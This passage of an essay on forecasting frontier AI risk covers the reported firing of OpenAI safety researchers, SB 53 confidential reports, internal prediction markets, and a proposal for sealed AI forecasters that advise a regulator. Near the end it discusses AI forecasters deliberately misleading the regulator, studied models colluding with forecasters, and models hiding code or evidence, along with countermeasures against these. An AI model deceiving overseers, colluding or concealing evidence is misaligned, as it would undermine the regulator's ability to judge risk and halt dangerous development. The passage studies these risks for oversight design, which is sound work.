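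OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a breach of trust. The company insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

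The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, says that Wang had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

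Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers can describe only what they know of it. Both accounts may be partly right, since Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way. Whichever is right, anyone at OpenAI who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator now has a strong reason to say less, and a forecast based on such conversations will leave out more.

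The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI denied abandoning that commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A forecasting panel should therefore get written permission in advance that names the people an expert may talk to and the kinds of results they may discuss. Giving reviewers direct access to test results also puts fewer employees in this position.

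### Confidential reports to California

A regulator can ask companies for the evidence without involving individual employees. Under SB 53, companies already send confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months according to Buck. These summaries cover unreleased models, which public benchmarks miss, and their confidentiality keeps companies' secrets from competitors.

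But the company writes the summary and need not include a probability. Even an honest summary can mislead, as Anthropic's survey shows. In a summary for California, Anthropic would have reported that none of 16 staff thought the model met the threshold, and an official who couldn't see the survey would have had no reason to ask about the missing answer.

The office could learn much more by adding a short forecasting exercise. If five companies each answered ten questions a quarter about internal results due in the next three months, the office would have 200 scored forecasts after a year, enough to see whether one company's forecasts were consistently too low. The office should choose the questions itself, because a company could otherwise pick easy ones. It would also need to inspect some of the results, because a company that reports the outcomes of its own forecasts could improve its score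 by delaying a test.

### Markets with staked money

An internal prediction market could reveal what employees know without asking anyone to write a report. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) suggests that companies give employees seed money that they must use to trade. This ensures that the market has some traders and that they don't risk their own savings.

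An employee who doesn't want to reveal anything can easily evade the obligation by spending the whole stake on equal numbers of Yes and No shares. A Yes share and a No share together always pay $1, and Hanson's market maker charges $1 for the pair, so the employee gets the whole stake back and the price doesn't change. Letting employees keep their profits would encourage them to use what they know, though the profits would need to outweigh any fear that managers will identify them. As at Google, managers would also have to tolerate questions with embarrassing answers. If the price is meant to inform a regulator, the company must send it automatically, since otherwise it could report only the prices it likes.

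### AI forecasters in a sealed room

Abaluck's main proposal uses AI forecasters instead of employees. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasters, built on different companies' models, with read-only access to every frontier company's code, training runs and research notes. They would work in secure environments without outbound network access. Each would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming that the company carried on as planned. Only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator would leave the secure environments. If a probability passed a set limit, the regulator would halt further development until the forecast fell again.

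The questions would be as precise as those on a betting exchange. In one example, forecasters assume that OpenAI offers general access to a model called GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. They estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident, caused in substantial part by access to that model, then kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029.

This design would solve several problems that human panels can't. An AI forecaster has no shares or colleagues to protect, and it can read far more than one employee sees. It could also combine evidence from different companies. In the earlier example of an algorithm at company A and a chip at company B, neither insider knew enough to forecast the result, but a forecaster with access to both companies' information would know enough.

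The accuracy of AI forecasters is easier to check than that of busy experts. Abaluck proposes scoring the AI forecasters on frequent events, such as release dates, unreleased models' benchmark results and minor security incidents, and comparing them with superforecasters and prediction markets. With twenty questions a month at each of four companies, an agency would collect 960 outcomes a year, compared with perhaps fifteen test questions for a human panel. The agency could start testing sooner by giving the AI forecasters a company's records up to some past date and asking them about later results. Internal results that the company never published would make especially good questions, as long as no model had seen them in training.

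In June 2026, Abaluck judged the best models to be less accurate than proven superforecasters and wanted human forecasts alongside the models' until the models caught up. The models have since roughly caught up on ordinary public questions, but those questions don't test whether they can recognise danger from reading a company's code and notes.

The AI forecasters might also mislead the regulator deliberately. Abaluck worries that the models under study could collude with the forecasters, and suggests using several forecasters from different sources, hiding their identities from the companies, and raising an alarm at any sign of communication. But few companies make models good enough for the job, so most of the forecasters would probably come from the companies under examination. Companies or their models could also hide evidence. Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties, up to criminal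 charges, but concedes that nobody can entirely prevent models from hiding code. Some evidence is never written down, such as the impressions on which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer relied, and companies that know an AI is reading their notes may write fewer of them.

Publishing a forecast can reveal a company's secrets even if the forecast is only a probability. If the published chance that company A will soon have a certain capability jumps from 20% to 60%, its competitors learn that something has worked. To limit this, the agency could show the forecasts only to the regulator, or publish them late and as broad ranges.

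Halting a release when the forecast risk passes a limit also prevents anyone from checking the most important forecasts. Suppose the AI forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 12% if a company releases a model, and the regulator blocks the release. Nobody will learn whether 12% was reasonable or ten times too high. Events can eventually expose forecasts that are too low, but a forecast that is too high can prevent the release that would have tested it. The company would have good reason to claim that the number was wrong, and the regulator could point only to the forecasters' record on more ordinary questions. Abaluck leaves the exact limit for later work, though he would want immediate action if the chance of human extinction within a year passed 10%. A less drastic first step, at a lower limit, would be an audit in which cleared human reviewers read the sealed explanations and look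 for the evidence behind the number before anyone orders a halt.
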